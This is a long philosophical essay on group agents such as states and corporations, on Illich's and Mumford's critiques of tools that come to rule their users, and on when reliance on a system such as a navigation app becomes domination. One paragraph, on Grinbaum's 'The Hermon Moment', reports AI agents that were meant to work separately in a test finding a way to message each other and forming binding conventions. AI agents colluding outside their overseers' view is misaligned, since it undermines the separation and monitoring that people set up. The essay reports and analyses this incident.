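Runciman starts from Hobbes, who compared the state to an automaton, a machine that moves itself as a watch does. Hobbes believed that crowds and parliaments tend to be more foolish than the individuals in them, and he wanted a state that would function even under a stupid king. Its advantage was the scale on which it could act, not its intelligence. Runciman thinks this is also why modern states and corporations spread so widely. They follow a design that works in very different places. His examples are Denmark and South Korea, which have little in common except prosperity.

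A group can combine its members' strength, their judgement, or both. Runciman gives an example of both: a management training exercise in which team members decide together how to cross an imaginary river and then help each other over. The migrant workers who built the stadiums for the 2022 World Cup in Qatar supplied strength but had little say in the project. A company's directors may make decisions together and leave the danger to others. So even a group with a very effective collective will may include people who contribute only their labour.

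In *Cyborgs Old & New*, a review of Runciman's book, Smith calls the state and the corporation "artificial intelligences". Runciman is more cautious and says that Hobbes's state is not really a robot and not exactly an AI either. List comes closer to Smith's wording, suggesting that group agents are a special case of AI whose hardware is social instead of electronic.

The comparison is weakest here because people make up a state but only design and start an AI system. A government cannot act if its police and clerks stop obeying, and a company's employees can strike, resign or talk to a journalist. A computer program has no members who could do any of this. Runciman acknowledges that states and corporations have so far never become entirely independent of the people who make them up, and he worries that AI could help them do so.

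Spencer had a different objection to Hobbes, which also applies to Runciman. In *The Social Organism* (1860), he complained that Hobbes had described society as an organism in its structure but a machine in its origin. Nobody had ordered millions of people in Lancashire to make cotton cloth or others in Yorkshire to make woollens. The division of labour grew as people pursued their own welfare. The objection is good for markets and fair for many states, but it has less force against companies, whose founders draw up articles and register them on a particular day.

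*The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI* (2026) examines how far teams of AI agents resemble human organisations. Both face some of the same problems in dividing and coordinating work. But human organisations also depend on trust, identity and accountability, and discussion by a committee of AI agents does not make a decision legitimate. The paper calls such teams a "partial organizational analogue", distinct from both neutral tools and human teams.

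Runciman's deeper worry is that artificial agents have no conscience. Piovarchy (2023), in *Attributionist Group Agent Responsibility*, discusses a related argument by the philosopher Thompson. A company can believe that it has broken a rule and can issue an apology. But Thompson argues that its attitudes can be directed only at propositions, such as "we broke a rule", and never at a person, so it cannot care about anyone. A possible reply is that a company cares about its staff if it reliably buys them safety equipment at the expense of its profits.

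Piovarchy also imagines a company whose constitution forbids it to consider any reason for protecting the environment at the expense of profit. Its directors may all love the forest the company is cutting down, but their concern cannot influence its decisions. List and Pettit doubt that this would happen often. Milder versions are easy to find, though, such as an official who sympathises with an applicant but has no box on the form to record why.

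### Groups that include AI

Some groups now include machines as members. *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (2026), a review of research on such groups, quotes earlier work concluding that nobody can deduce what a mixed group will do from the behaviour of people or machines alone.

*AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) reports an experiment on how mixed groups of people and AI agents form conventions. Members repeatedly described things to each other, and the researchers varied the proportion of agents. Adding more agents did not change the groups steadily in one direction. People at first resisted expressions they took to be AI-generated, but as the agents' wording converged on the group's norm, the pressure to conform increasingly overcame this resistance. Choosing words in a game matters much less than choosing a policy, but the finding suggests that a mixed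 group can settle on something its human members were at first reluctant to accept.

Whether a group of people and machines can be a single agent depends on what agency requires. *Cognitive Integration for Hybrid Collective Agency* (2025) argues that such a group is a genuine collective agent if its members' goals align, their abilities complement each other and they interact in a stable way. These conditions seem too easy to meet. A driver and a satellite navigation system arguably satisfy all of them, but it would be odd to call the pair a collective agent.

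AI agents can also form groups by themselves. In *The Hermon Moment*, Grinbaum (2026) discusses an incident in which AI agents that were supposed to work separately in a test found a way to message each other and developed shared conventions that some of them treated as binding. He judges that this collective was more than a statistical aggregate but less than a corporate agent, because its membership kept changing and it lacked a unified procedure for reaching decisions, which even a court of three judges has.

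### Where the feeling is

Even if states and companies are agents, their aims might matter morally only because they matter to people. A chess program, for example, has the aim of winning, but nobody wrongs it by beating it.

Spencer took the comparison between societies and organisms further than almost anyone, but he used it to defend the individual. In an 1860 essay, he argued that both grow and become more complex, that their parts come to depend on each other, and that the whole outlives the parts. He thought most of the differences were smaller than they looked, but one was important. In an animal, only a special tissue has feeling, so it is right for the rest of the body to serve it, whereas in a society every member has feeling and the community as a whole has no consciousness. Spencer concluded that the state exists solely for the benefit of its citizens.

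Spencer repeated the argument in *The Principles of Sociology*, writing that there is "no social sensorium", meaning that feeling is not concentrated in any one part of society. He therefore concluded that the welfare of a society, considered apart from that of its members, is "not an end to be sought". His idea of an organism made this conclusion easier to reach. According to Elwick's *Herbert Spencer and the Disunity of the Social Organism*, Spencer had learned about invertebrates whose parts are surprisingly independent, and he pictured a body as something like a political assembly.

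Spencer also claimed that manual workers feel less than educated people do. The argument is better without this claim, because he gave no good evidence for it and by his own reasoning it would make the workers' welfare count for less.

Spencer's argument does need the assumption that only something capable of feeling can have a welfare that matters for its own sake. List defends a similar condition, that nothing has intrinsic moral significance unless it is conscious or has the potential to be. He thinks companies fail this test because consciousness seems to require highly integrated information processing, with massive internal feedback, as in a mammal's brain. This relies on a disputed theory of consciousness, though List believes other theories might support the same conclusion. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argued in 2015 that if consciousness is purely physical, the United States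 is probably conscious. If it were conscious, Spencer's argument would fail for it. But nobody would know what pleased or hurt it, so its consciousness would give politicians no reason to put its supposed happiness above that of its citizens.

A group might also have feelings through its members. When a company apologises, some employees may feel real guilt on its behalf, and perhaps this helps make the company a suitable target for blame. Their distress on its behalf might also give the company some claim to good treatment. But that distress already counts as the employees' own, and counting it again for the company would give people inside organisations more weight than people outside them.

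### The separateness of persons

Spencer's argument rules out sacrificing citizens to the state, but not sacrificing some citizens for the sake of others. A government that does the latter often says it is acting for the good of society.

A person who goes to the dentist accepts pain now to avoid worse pain later, which makes sense because the same person gets the benefit. John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), objected that utilitarianism, which aims at the greatest total welfare, extends this reasoning to society as though all its members were one person. If a policy ruins a thousand people and slightly enriches a million others, nobody both suffers the loss and enjoys the larger total gain. Robert Nozick made the same point in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), arguing that no social entity undergoes a sacrifice for its own good, because there are only individual people, each with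 one life to lead. Philosophers call this the separateness of persons.

Utilitarians can accept that people are separate and still compare what happens to them. If a hospital has one dose of a drug that could save either one patient or five who each need less of it, most people think it should save the five. Separateness therefore cannot forbid every trade-off between people. Rawls and Nozick drew opposite conclusions from it. Rawls wanted institutions that the worst-off could accept, which can require a lot of redistribution, whereas Nozick thought most redistributive taxation was on a par with forced labour. Separateness does establish that anyone who imposes a loss has to justify it to the person who bears it, and that a gain to "society" is not enough of a justification.

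Karl Popper attacked the organic picture of the state in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). Plato had written that the individual exists for the sake of the whole, and Popper saw this idea as the root of totalitarian thinking. He thought Plato had made it attractive by confusing individualism with selfishness. A nurse who looks after strangers because each of them matters is an individualist in Popper's sense but isn't selfish, while a man who cares only about his tribe's victory is a collectivist and may be selfish on its behalf.

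Popper also argued that a free society is not like an organism, because its members compete for each other's positions, while an animal's legs have no tendency to become its brain. Honey bee workers do compete with their queen to lay eggs, but they police each other strictly, and a state that wanted the unity of a hive would have to police its citizens' ambitions just as strictly.

Neither Popper's argument nor Spencer's refutes List, because he does not think that a group agent resembles a body or that its members exist for its sake. He and Pettit describe their method as individualist.

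### Goods that exist only in shared life

G. W. F. Hegel would have found this way of thinking inadequate. In the *Philosophy of Right* (1821) he argued that people become free by growing up in families, doing work that others recognise, and living under laws they can regard as their own, rather than first becoming complete individuals and then setting up a state to protect their property. He therefore saw the state as much more than a useful device. Popper read him as an apologist for Prussian power, a reading that many later scholars reject. Hegel also insisted that a modern state must let its citizens pursue their own interests and find satisfaction in doing so.

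In the twentieth century, several philosophers known as communitarians developed related ideas. Michael Sandel argued that some loyalties, such as those to a family or a people, are part of who a person is, so treating them as choices is misleading. Charles Taylor distinguished two kinds of good that people produce together. No household could build a flood dam alone, but each gets its own share of the protection. A friendship, by contrast, is good partly because both friends understand it in the same way. Taylor thought that a language or a culture can also be good in this irreducibly social sense.

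This is a serious objection to measuring a community's value by adding up the separate benefits to its members. If the last speakers of a language were each paid enough to make up for the inconvenience of learning another, something valuable would still be lost.

A language can be worth preserving without having interests, as a painting or a valley can. None of these has a point of view from which things are good or bad. The communitarian argument gives people a reason to protect shared goods and sometimes to make sacrifices for them, but the goods have no welfare of their own to weigh against people's. Quebec, for example, restricts access to state-funded schooling in English to preserve French. Taylor defended the province's aim of ensuring that future generations would also speak French. A parent who objects to the restriction bears a burden for the sake of something other people value,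 and the government owes that parent a justification based on its value to those people.

### Rights for useful groups

Even a group whose interests do not count for their own sake may need legal rights. List distinguishes rights that rest on the holder's own moral significance from "derivative" rights, which rest on the good they do for others. A university needs to own buildings, hire staff and sign contracts to teach. Its right to do so comes from the interests of the students, staff and public it serves. List would allow AI systems only derivative rights, and he separately proposes conditions for licensing such systems in high-stakes settings.

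List's view gives a usable test for disputes about corporate rights, namely whether the right serves human beings. In *Citizens United* (2010), the US Supreme Court gave companies and other organisations a broad right to spend money on political speech. That right may pass the test for some organisations and not others. A newspaper company could hardly inform its readers without a right to publish opinions about candidates. The case for letting a mining company pay for election advertising is much weaker, because its owners and employees can already speak and donate as citizens.

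Derivative rights can protect people against the state as well. A government finds it harder to silence a church or trade union that owns its hall than to silence scattered believers or workers, so members have reason to want the organisation's rights to be secure. But these rights last only as long as the reasons for them do. If a university kept its endowment but stopped teaching, a legislature could dissolve it without wronging the university, although the legislature might still owe something to the staff, pensioners and donors.

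## Can a tool come to rule the people who use it?

People may arrange their homes, jobs and habits around a technology, which makes it hard to get rid of once it no longer serves them. A university that no longer teaches is much easier to get rid of, because a legislature can dissolve it.

A hammer has no aims, so it cannot rule anyone as a master rules a slave. Writers who argue that tools come to rule their users mostly mean that a machine may give its owner power over the people who work it, or that it may change people's surroundings, or what they want, until they spend much of their effort meeting its requirements. A change of owner might end the first problem without solving the others.

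### The worker and the machine

Marx wrote in *Capital Volume One* (1867) that the craftsman uses a tool, whereas in the factory "the machine makes use of" the worker. A craftsman decides when to make each movement and can slow down when he is tired, but a worker in a steam-powered mill has to keep pace with the engine.

Skill also passes from the worker to the machine. Marx described a ribbon loom that an inexperienced boy could operate by pushing a rod back and forth. When almost anyone can learn a job quickly, an employer can easily replace a worker who complains. Some employers introduced machines partly for this reason. After the engineers' strikes of 1851, the inventor James Nasmyth brought in self-acting machine tools that boys could supervise. He told an official commission that he had cut the number of men he employed from 1,500 to 750 and considerably increased his profits.

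Marx blamed the way capitalists used machinery, not the machinery itself. Andrew Ure, an enthusiast for factories, had described the factory both as workers tending machines together and as a vast automaton with workers among its organs. Marx thought the first description could fit any large-scale use of machinery, but the second fitted only its use by capitalists. He argued that machinery could shorten the working day, but lengthened it because owners used it to make more profit. He thought the workers who smashed power looms had not yet learned to distinguish the machine from the way employers used it.

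On this view, the owner rules through the tool, and people could keep the machines if they changed who controlled them. The Soviet Union tested part of this view when it abolished private factory owners but kept the assembly line. Its workers still had to follow the pace of the machines. A defender of Marx can fairly reply that Soviet workers never controlled the factories either, but the case does show that removing private owners is not enough to free workers from that pace.

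### Machines made of people

The American historian and critic Lewis Mumford thought the problem was thousands of years older than capitalism. In *Authoritarian and Democratic Technics* (1964), he distinguished two kinds of technology that had existed side by side since the late Stone Age. Democratic technics are small-scale methods that a craftsman or farmer controls, even when he uses machines. Authoritarian technics are powerful and centrally controlled. They began around the fourth millennium BC, when kings organised thousands of labourers into work armies. Mumford called these armies machines with human beings as their specialised, replaceable parts.

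Such a machine had a serious weakness, because the people who made it up could disobey. It also stopped working if a link in the chain of command failed. Mumford argued that automation had finally ended the system's dependence on people whose purposes might differ from its own.

Mumford also tried to explain why people in democracies accept this. The system offers them a "magnificent bribe" of food, housing, fast transport, medical care and entertainment, in quantities that even a privileged minority could hardly have had before. He did not deny that these goods were real, but he argued that in return people must take everything the system offers and ask for nothing it does not provide.

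The idea of a bribe explains how a system can gain a hold on people without threatening them, but Mumford exaggerated the terms, since someone can buy a washing machine and refuse a television. He also made small-scale work sound freer than it often was. A potter who controls the clay on the wheel may still be under someone else's control. Mumford wrote that no slave-driver's whip had left its mark on the pottery of fifth-century Athens, yet Athenian workshops used slaves.

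### When efficiency becomes the goal

The French sociologist Jacques Ellul was concerned more with people's standards than with machines. *The Technological Society* (1954) used "technique" to mean any method that people adopt because it is the most efficient. In the political theorist Langdon Winner's reconstruction of Ellul's argument, in *Autonomous Technology* (1977), people begin with aims such as happiness or justice, assume they already know what these involve, and look for the best means of achieving them. As the means improve, people spend more of their time comparing methods, which they judge by efficiency. In the end they still talk about liberty or justice, but the words no longer influence what they choose.

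Measurement can narrow people's aims in a similar way. Winner describes a visit from a researcher who wanted his opinion of the gas company. Winner had strong views about the private ownership of utilities, but the questionnaire covered only matters such as whether the staff were prompt and courteous. The company could then treat his answers as the views of the public.

Ellul thought people could refuse to adopt the most efficient method, but would then be at a disadvantage against those who adopted it. This account fits a farmer who dislikes tractors but has to sell grain at the same price as neighbours who use them, but it fits poorly when someone bakes bread at home for pleasure, because they compete with nobody. Ellul treated far too much of life like the farmer's case.

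Winner's term "reverse adaptation" means "the adjustment of human ends to match the character of the available means". The wish to get around becomes a wish to own a car, and the need to communicate becomes a need for telephone service. Winner finds two explanations for this shift in the literature. People who must be fast and efficient at work may carry those standards into the rest of their lives, and start to judge reading by words per minute. Institutions can also arrange decisions so that only technical considerations influence them. When American college entrance tests consisted of multiple-choice questions, for example, schools had less reason to teach writing.

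The schools did not have to remain in that position. The College Board, which runs the tests, added an essay to its main exam in 2005, though it dropped the essay in 2021. Winner denies that technology simply drives itself. He compares it to a car that still has a driver, but one with less control than the ordinary idea of a tool suggests.

New means can also give people aims they are glad to have. A child may come to love music only because her parents own a piano. Reverse adaptation becomes a problem when people would reject the new aim if they compared it with the one it replaced. A teacher might reject her new aim when she realises that she no longer teaches her pupils to write.

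### Convivial tools and the two thresholds

Ivan Illich was a Catholic priest who directed a research centre in Mexico. According to Cayley's *Ivan Illich*, he reluctantly withdrew from Church service and turned his attention to modern institutions such as education, medicine and law. Illich shared Mumford's concern about scale but explained more precisely how a useful tool goes wrong.

In *Tools for Conviviality*, Illich (1973) counted anything that people rationally design for a purpose as a tool, including drills, schools and marriage laws. He called a tool convivial if anyone can easily use it, as often or as seldom as they like, for a purpose of their own. One person's use must not prevent another's, nobody must need a certificate to use the tool, and its existence must not oblige anyone to use it. The telephone was one of his examples, because anyone with a coin could call whomever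 they chose and say whatever they wanted. A convivial tool need not be simple, and Illich accepted that a good society would need some tools that failed his conditions, such as trains.

Illich (1974) described the alphabet and the printing press as almost ideally convivial, but in a modern city nobody can really choose not to read. An adult who cannot read struggles to fill in a form or find a job. Yet most people would say that literacy has given them more control over their lives, so we cannot conclude that a tool harms people just because it has become compulsory.

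Illich argued that institutions pass through two thresholds, or "watersheds". At the first, new knowledge solves a clearly stated problem and people can measure the improvement. In his view, medicine reached this point around 1913, when a patient with a standard disease began to have a better than even chance of getting effective treatment from a medical graduate. Further expansion then brings less and less benefit until, past the second threshold, it does more harm than good. Illich thought medicine had reached the second threshold by the mid-1950s, when doctors' treatments were creating drug-resistant microbes, hospitals were prolonging sick lives at great cost, and professionals were keeping families from caring for their own relatives.

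The general idea is plausible. Antibiotics can save someone with pneumonia, but taken for a cold they do no good and encourage resistance. But medicine as a whole did not pass such a point in the 1950s. Life expectancy in the United States has risen by about nine years since 1955, and although medicine does not deserve all the credit, such a rise would be unlikely if it mainly caused suffering. Illich's other forecasts are also a reason for caution. He wrote that feeding the hungry would increase starvation by 1985, but the share of people in poor countries without enough to eat fell substantially over that period.

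### Radical monopoly

An ordinary monopoly limits a buyer's choice of brand. If Coca-Cola were the only soft drink on sale in Nicaragua, a thirsty person could still drink water. Illich used "radical monopoly" for the more serious case in which one type of product removes the alternatives to itself. In Los Angeles, he wrote, cars had practically ruled out walking and cycling, regardless of whether people drove Fords or Chevrolets.

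A tool can come to rule its users without anyone planning it. For example, shops and workplaces can spread out along the roads until people need a car to reach them. The roads also cut through neighbourhoods and make walking slower and more dangerous. Illich gave a similar example from South America, where many people had always gone barefoot. They had to buy shoes once schools, employers and public offices refused to admit them without them, although the shoe industry had not conspired to cause this.

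Each purchase in such a process may be voluntary, but together they leave everyone with less choice. Communities lose too. Ill Will's *Illich as Revolutionary* points out that Illich defined conviviality as "individual freedom realized in personal interdependence", so he did not want people to be self-sufficient individuals. A family that is no longer allowed to bury its dead without an undertaker loses something its members used to do for each other.

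Illich disagreed with Marx about ownership. He thought multilane highway networks and compulsory school systems were destructive whether they belonged to shareholders, the state or a workers' commune. In his view, even free, fast public transport for everyone would leave passengers equally captive.

### How fast is a car?

The best-known part of Illich's case is his estimate, in *Energy and Equity* (1973), that the typical American man devoted more than 1,600 hours a year to his car. This included driving, sitting in traffic and parking, as well as working to pay for the car, petrol, tolls, insurance, taxes and fines. He travelled 7,500 miles a year, or 4.7 miles for each hour he devoted to the car, which is only slightly faster than walking at three or four miles per hour.

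Illich gave no source or breakdown for the 1,600 hours. The figure roughly matches his statement that traffic took 28% of people's time, if he meant waking time. He also wrote that the man spent four hours a day on his car, which comes to only 1,460 hours a year and a speed of just over five miles per hour.

The figure for hours of paid work is more doubtful. Driving 7,500 miles at an average of 20 miles per hour takes 375 hours. Allowing another 125 hours for parking and other delays leaves 1,100 hours of work to pay for the car. American workers earned about four dollars an hour on average in 1973, so those hours would have earned them $4,400, roughly the price of a new car. Few drivers can have spent that much every year.

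The table shows the result if the car costs $1,500 a year instead, a figure assumed for illustration. Driving and parking still take 500 hours, and the calculation ignores income tax.

| Hourly wage | Hours worked to pay for the car | Total hours | Effective speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | 750 | 1,250 | 6 mph |
| $4 | 375 | 875 | 9 mph |
| $20 | 75 | 575 | 13 mph |

On these assumptions, the average worker's car is about twice as fast as Illich claimed. But he also said that a cyclist travels three or four times as fast as a walker, or between 9 and 16 miles per hour, and a bicycle costs very little. So his comparison with walking looks exaggerated, but a bicycle would still match or beat the average worker's car over distances people can cycle. *Social ideology of the motorcar* (2002), a short web note, contains a similar guess that higher wages and cheaper motoring have made cars a bit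 faster by this measure, though probably still slower than bicycles. The table also supports Illich's claim that speed favours the rich, since the same car on the same road is more than twice as fast for the best-paid driver as for the worst-paid.

Illich's calculation leaves out both costs and benefits. He mentioned but did not count the hours people spend in hospitals, traffic courts and garages because of cars, and he had no measure of the noise and pollution. He also ignored the passengers and shopping a car carries, and the better job it may let someone take 20 miles away. His average is a poor guide to a single trip, because a person who already owns a car has paid most of the cost.

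Even on Illich's figures, a man who had to travel 7,500 miles would save time by driving, since walking that far at four miles per hour takes 1,875 hours. Illich would have answered that the man had to go so far only because cars had spread everything out. This claim is more important, but the calculation cannot prove it because it counts every mile as a benefit, including the extra miles to a supermarket that replaced the shop around the corner.

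Illich thought the trouble began when vehicles exceeded about 15 miles per hour, though he admitted there was little research on how vehicles affect people's use of time. Speed alone seems unlikely to be decisive. A fast train between two cities need not put village shops out of business. In *Tools for Conviviality*, Illich accepted some high-speed travel between cities if it did not impose the same speed on other routes.

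### How users change their tools

Many historians and sociologists of technology reject the idea that a tool's structure determines its effects. In the 1980s Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker, who helped to found social constructionism in the study of technology, examined the early bicycle. Athletic young men admired the high-wheeled model because it was daring, while many women and older men thought it dangerous. Makers tried many designs before the low "safety" bicycle prevailed, partly because air-filled tyres made it faster and more comfortable. The design of the bicycle, the tool Illich admired most, therefore came out of a disagreement about what bicycles were for.

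The telephone has a similar history. The sociologist Claude Fischer found that American telephone companies spent decades promoting it for business and errands, and often disapproved of customers who used it to chat, but the customers kept chatting. The French telephone service introduced Minitel, a network of home terminals, in the early 1980s mainly to provide information, and users turned it into a popular way of sending messages to each other. The philosopher Andrew Feenberg used this case to argue that engineers' designs reflect social choices, which users and citizens can reopen.

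These cases are strong evidence against Ellul's view that people have little room to redirect technology. They also raise a difficulty for Illich. *Tools for Conviviality Argument Insight Influence* (2022) reads his book as showing that users' intentions cannot make just any tool convivial. That seems right about a strip mine, but users' intentions did a great deal to make the telephone as convivial as Illich found it.

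However, it is much easier to redirect a technology before a society has been built around it. A Los Angeles resident who wants to walk to work cannot move the office closer. Changing a city takes collective action, as in the Netherlands, where protests in the 1970s over children killed by cars helped persuade governments to build safe cycle routes. The Dutch now make more than a quarter of their trips by bicycle, although most households own a car. Illich was right that people would need politics to loosen a radical monopoly, but the Dutch did it without limiting every vehicle to the speed of a bicycle.

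### When the tool is part of the mind

All these arguments assume that a user and a tool are separate. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers questioned this in *The Extended Mind* (1998). They imagined two people who want to visit a museum. Inga remembers that it is on 53rd Street and goes there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up the address in his notebook. Clark and Chalmers argued that the notebook is part of Otto's mind because it does for him what memory does for Inga. In their view, it qualifies because he always has it with him, can consult it easily and trusts it automatically. They also suggested, less confidently, that he must have previously accepted the information in it.

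If they are right, relying heavily on a tool does not by itself make a person less independent. Inga could not manage without her memory, but nobody thinks it rules her. This is a good reply to Illich and Mumford when they treat dependence as a loss in itself. Some philosophers answer that Otto's mind stops at his skull and that he only uses the notebook, but he relies on the notebook just as much either way.

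The argument does not show that Otto is in control. Suppose a company stored his notebook on its own computers and could alter the entries or charge him to read them. He would trust a false address as readily as a true one, because automatic trust is part of what made the notebook count as his memory. If the notebook is part of his mind, the company's power over him is more serious than it would be if the notebook were only a tool.

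### Is AI a tool or an agent?

The historian Yuval Noah Harari said in a television interview that AI "is not a tool, it is an agent", because it can make decisions and invent ideas by itself. Margaryan (2025), in *AI is not an agent*, an essay for the Oxford Internet Institute, calls this view wrong. Margaryan defines an agent as something that acts with forethought and intention, and can regulate and reflect on its own conduct, which machines currently cannot do. Margaryan argues that AI should be a tool with a person "at the helm", and that calling machines agents obscures the power of the people who design and control them.

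Vallor (2024), in *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, similarly objects to the word "superhuman". Vallor argues that AI systems can solve some problems faster than people but have no feelings or experience, and that calling them more than human leads people to undervalue their own agency.

Chai and Railton (2025) argue in *Agency in Humans and AI* that AI systems can be agents to some degree. They list seven capacities that make up agency: representing one's surroundings, pursuing goals, forming expectations, making decisions, planning, learning from results, and doing all this without outside control. Even a robot vacuum cleaner that maps a room and responds to dust has a little agency. A driverless taxi has considerably more. The passenger chooses the destination, but the taxi plans the route and has to brake in an emergency without asking her. Chai and Railton think this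 independence makes such systems both useful and risky.

Much of the disagreement comes from the definitions. A supermarket chain can meet List's definition, and many AI systems do. Margaryan also requires self-reflection. Even if Vallor is right that AI systems have no experience, they can pursue a goal in ways their users did not foresee.

A tool can also be an agent, though Harari and Margaryan both treat the two as alternatives. Aristotle's example is a ship's look-out, who served the helmsman as a tool while using his own judgement. An AI system that books a holiday can be a tool in the same way if it pursues the traveller's aims and she can correct it.

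Calling AI a tool does not guarantee that people will control it. Margaryan recognises this, and warns that users may come to depend on AI tools and on the logic built into them. Experiments are needed to find out whether AI assistants already weaken people's judgement, but a tool can become hard to give up without having any agency, as the car has. If a city relied so heavily on driverless taxis that it stopped maintaining its pavements, residents would find it equally hard to walk whether or not the taxis counted as agents.

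## When does relying on a system become subordination to it?

A driver visiting her sister in an unfamiliar city follows directions from a navigation app. She depends on the app to find the house, but she is not subordinate to it. She chose where to go, and the app only works out the turns. She can ignore a turn that looks wrong, and if she comes to dislike the app, she can delete it and buy a map.

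A few changes to this story make her position much worse, although the software stays almost the same.

### Four versions of a navigation app

Suppose the company behind the app starts taking money from a chain of petrol stations to send drivers past them. Without the app, the driver would take 40 minutes to reach her sister. The fastest route takes 28 minutes, but the app shows her one that takes 31 and passes one of the chain's stations. She still arrives sooner than she would have alone, but she doesn't know that the app has added three minutes to her journey to serve someone else's purpose.

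Suppose instead that she drives for a parcel company that requires the app. The company chooses her destinations, the software records every departure from the route, and she loses a shift if she departs from it too often. She can no longer ignore a turn she thinks is stupid, even though nobody is deceiving her. Real workplaces already come close to this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018, revised 2025) describes warehouse and delivery workers whose software assigns their work and cuts their paid hours or dismisses them if they miss its targets. They typically have no way to contest its decisions.

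In the last version, the city rebuilds its roads around the app. It takes down the street signs and changes the direction of one-way streets from hour to hour to even out traffic. The app doesn't mislead drivers, no employer requires it, and drivers choose their own destinations. But nobody can drive without it, so it is what Illich called a radical monopoly.

The versions differ in whose purposes the route serves, how much the driver knows, what she loses by refusing, and whether she has any alternative. Philosophers and social scientists who have tried to explain what makes some kinds of reliance objectionable have mostly concentrated on one of these differences.

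### What the driver would endorse

The American philosophers Gerald Dworkin and Harry Frankfurt argued in the 1970s that people can be autonomous even though others influence them all the time. On views like theirs, autonomy depends on whether a person endorses what moves her when she reflects on it. The driver visiting her sister would endorse the app's influence if she thought about it. Many drivers would object to the sold route once they found out, although some might accept a three-minute detour as a fair exchange for a free app, and the account rightly allows for both reactions.

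A system can shape the judgement people would use to assess it. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the social theorist Jon Elster discussed the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Philosophers call such a preference adaptive, because the person has come to want only what she can get.

In 1944, a year after the Bengal famine, researchers near Calcutta asked widows and widowers about their health. Of the widowers, 48.5% said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with 2.5% of the widows. Widows were generally worse off than widowers, and the economist Amartya Sen thought the widows had learned not to see their own condition as something to complain about.

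People can also absorb the standards of those above them, and then they comply without being threatened because they think the arrangement is right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a mother who taught her daughter to take smaller, more "ladylike" steps, and workers who accept any job, however meaningless, because their self-respect depends on not being slackers. The political theorist Michael Thompson calls such cases "constitutive domination".

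One way to detect an adaptive preference is to restore the missing option. If a fox still leaves the grapes alone when they hang within reach, it doesn't like grapes. The parcel company could let its drivers choose their own routes for a month and then ask which method they preferred. In many cases, however, the option can't be restored, as with a woman of 70 who cannot find out what she would have wanted with a different education.

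Another approach is to ask what people have reason to value, regardless of what they say they value. We can then say that a thoroughly indoctrinated person is in a bad position, but this also lets outsiders overrule her judgment of her own life. Many disabled people report that their lives go well, and they have good reason to resent anyone who dismisses this as adaptation.

When people may have adapted to a system, it seems best to examine their options without assuming that they are wrong about their own lives. Their endorsement is good evidence if they could have refused and knew what the alternatives were like. The approval of the slave brought up to believe in slavery counts for very little, because his master controlled both his upbringing and what would happen to him if he disagreed.

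### Guidance that serves the person

A driver might also be right to follow the app without having thought much about it, simply because it knows the roads better than she does. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz (2006), in *The Problem of Authority*, asked how anyone could justify "subjecting one's will to that of another". His answer, which he called the service conception, is that an authority is legitimate when it helps people do what they already have reason to do. Kirby (2017), in *The Service Conception*, sets out its main conditions:

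- The *normal justification thesis* requires that a person would conform better to the reasons that apply to her anyway by trying to follow the authority's directives than by not doing so.
- The *independence condition* requires that, on the matter in question, it is better to conform to those reasons than to decide for oneself.
- The *dependence thesis* requires the authority to base its directives on its own attempt to weigh the reasons that already apply to the people it directs.

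A legitimate directive replaces the person's own weighing of the reasons it covers. This is often why people use a guide, even though it can seem like a surrender of judgement. A driver who reconsiders the route at every junction, for example, will gain little from directions.

The independence condition explains why better guidance is not always welcome. Someone exploring a city on a free Sunday may enjoy it more if she gets lost. Even if an app could pick better friends for her than she would, she would still have reason to choose them herself. Raz thought each person should be part author of her own life, which she cannot be if someone else makes every important choice for her, however well.

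The sold route shows why the dependence thesis is also needed. The route the petrol chain paid for takes 31 minutes and the driver's own takes 40, so she does better by following the app, and the arrangement satisfies the normal justification thesis. It fails the dependence thesis because the company gave weight to the petrol chain's money, which is not one of her reasons for choosing a route. A financial adviser who steers clients towards funds that pay him a commission may fail it in the same way, even if his clients end up richer than they would have been without him.

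People who rely on a system may also find it hard to tell whether it serves them well. Raz compared following an authority to using a technical device, and held that people remain self-reliant in both cases because "it is one's own judgment which directs one to recognize the authority". But they need some basis for that judgment. A driver using a navigation app knows when she arrived, but she can't compare that with a faster route the app didn't show her.

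In his 2006 article, Raz says that people must be able to know that an authority is legitimate. Kirby argues that this leaves Raz with a dilemma. If a person must reliably believe that an authority meets the conditions, she keeps her self-reliance, but a wise government would have no authority over citizens who mistakenly reject it. If she need not believe it, the government may have authority over her even though her own judgement never led her to accept it. Placani also criticises the requirement that people be able to know, in *Joseph Raz’s Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*.

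Raz's conditions also leave out whether people can do anything if the guidance gets worse. *Legitimacy Democracy and Razian Authority* argues that the normal justification thesis does not capture what makes a democratic authority legitimate. Residents might get better bus routes from an unelected panel of transport experts than from an elected council, but they would lose the power to vote the planners out.

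### The kindly master

A Roman slave with an easygoing master might do much as he liked for years, but the Romans did not call him free, because he could do so only as long as his master allowed it. Philip Pettit, who wrote *Group Agency* with List, has built a theory of freedom on this idea. In *Domination and Subordination* (2026), he holds that one agent dominates another by having the power to interfere more or less at will in the other's choices. Interference includes removing an option, replacing it with a worse one, misrepresenting it, or threatening to do any of these.

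Pettit gives the example of an employer who could fire an employee for speaking out about the government but lets her say what she likes at election time. He says she has latitude but not freedom, because what she can say still depends on the employer's will. The theory explains why someone might worry about the navigation app even while its directions are honest. The company could start selling routes at any time, and a misleading route would misrepresent the user's options.

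*Digital Domination* (Hamilton, 2025) applies the theory to advertising and social media. In one example, a man shopping secretly for an engagement ring uses a private browser window because targeted advertisements might otherwise appear on other devices and spoil the surprise. He changes his behaviour even though no advertisement has revealed his plan.

Hamilton also discusses Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram's argument that algorithms could reduce domination because they have no will of their own and can take decisions away from officials who may be biased or in a bad mood. This is a fair point about a clerk who refuses benefits to people he dislikes, but someone writes the algorithm and can change it. Sparks and Jayaram accept this, and say that customers must be able to challenge a bank's lending algorithm so that it does not simply carry out its makers' will.

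The most common objection to Pettit's theory is that it implies domination is almost everywhere. A strong man could overpower most of his neighbours, and a nurse could push a patient down the stairs. If the ability to interfere were enough for domination, even gentle people would dominate those around them. Defenders reply that legal and social penalties limit this ability. The nurse cannot harm her patient at will if she would lose her job and go to prison for it.

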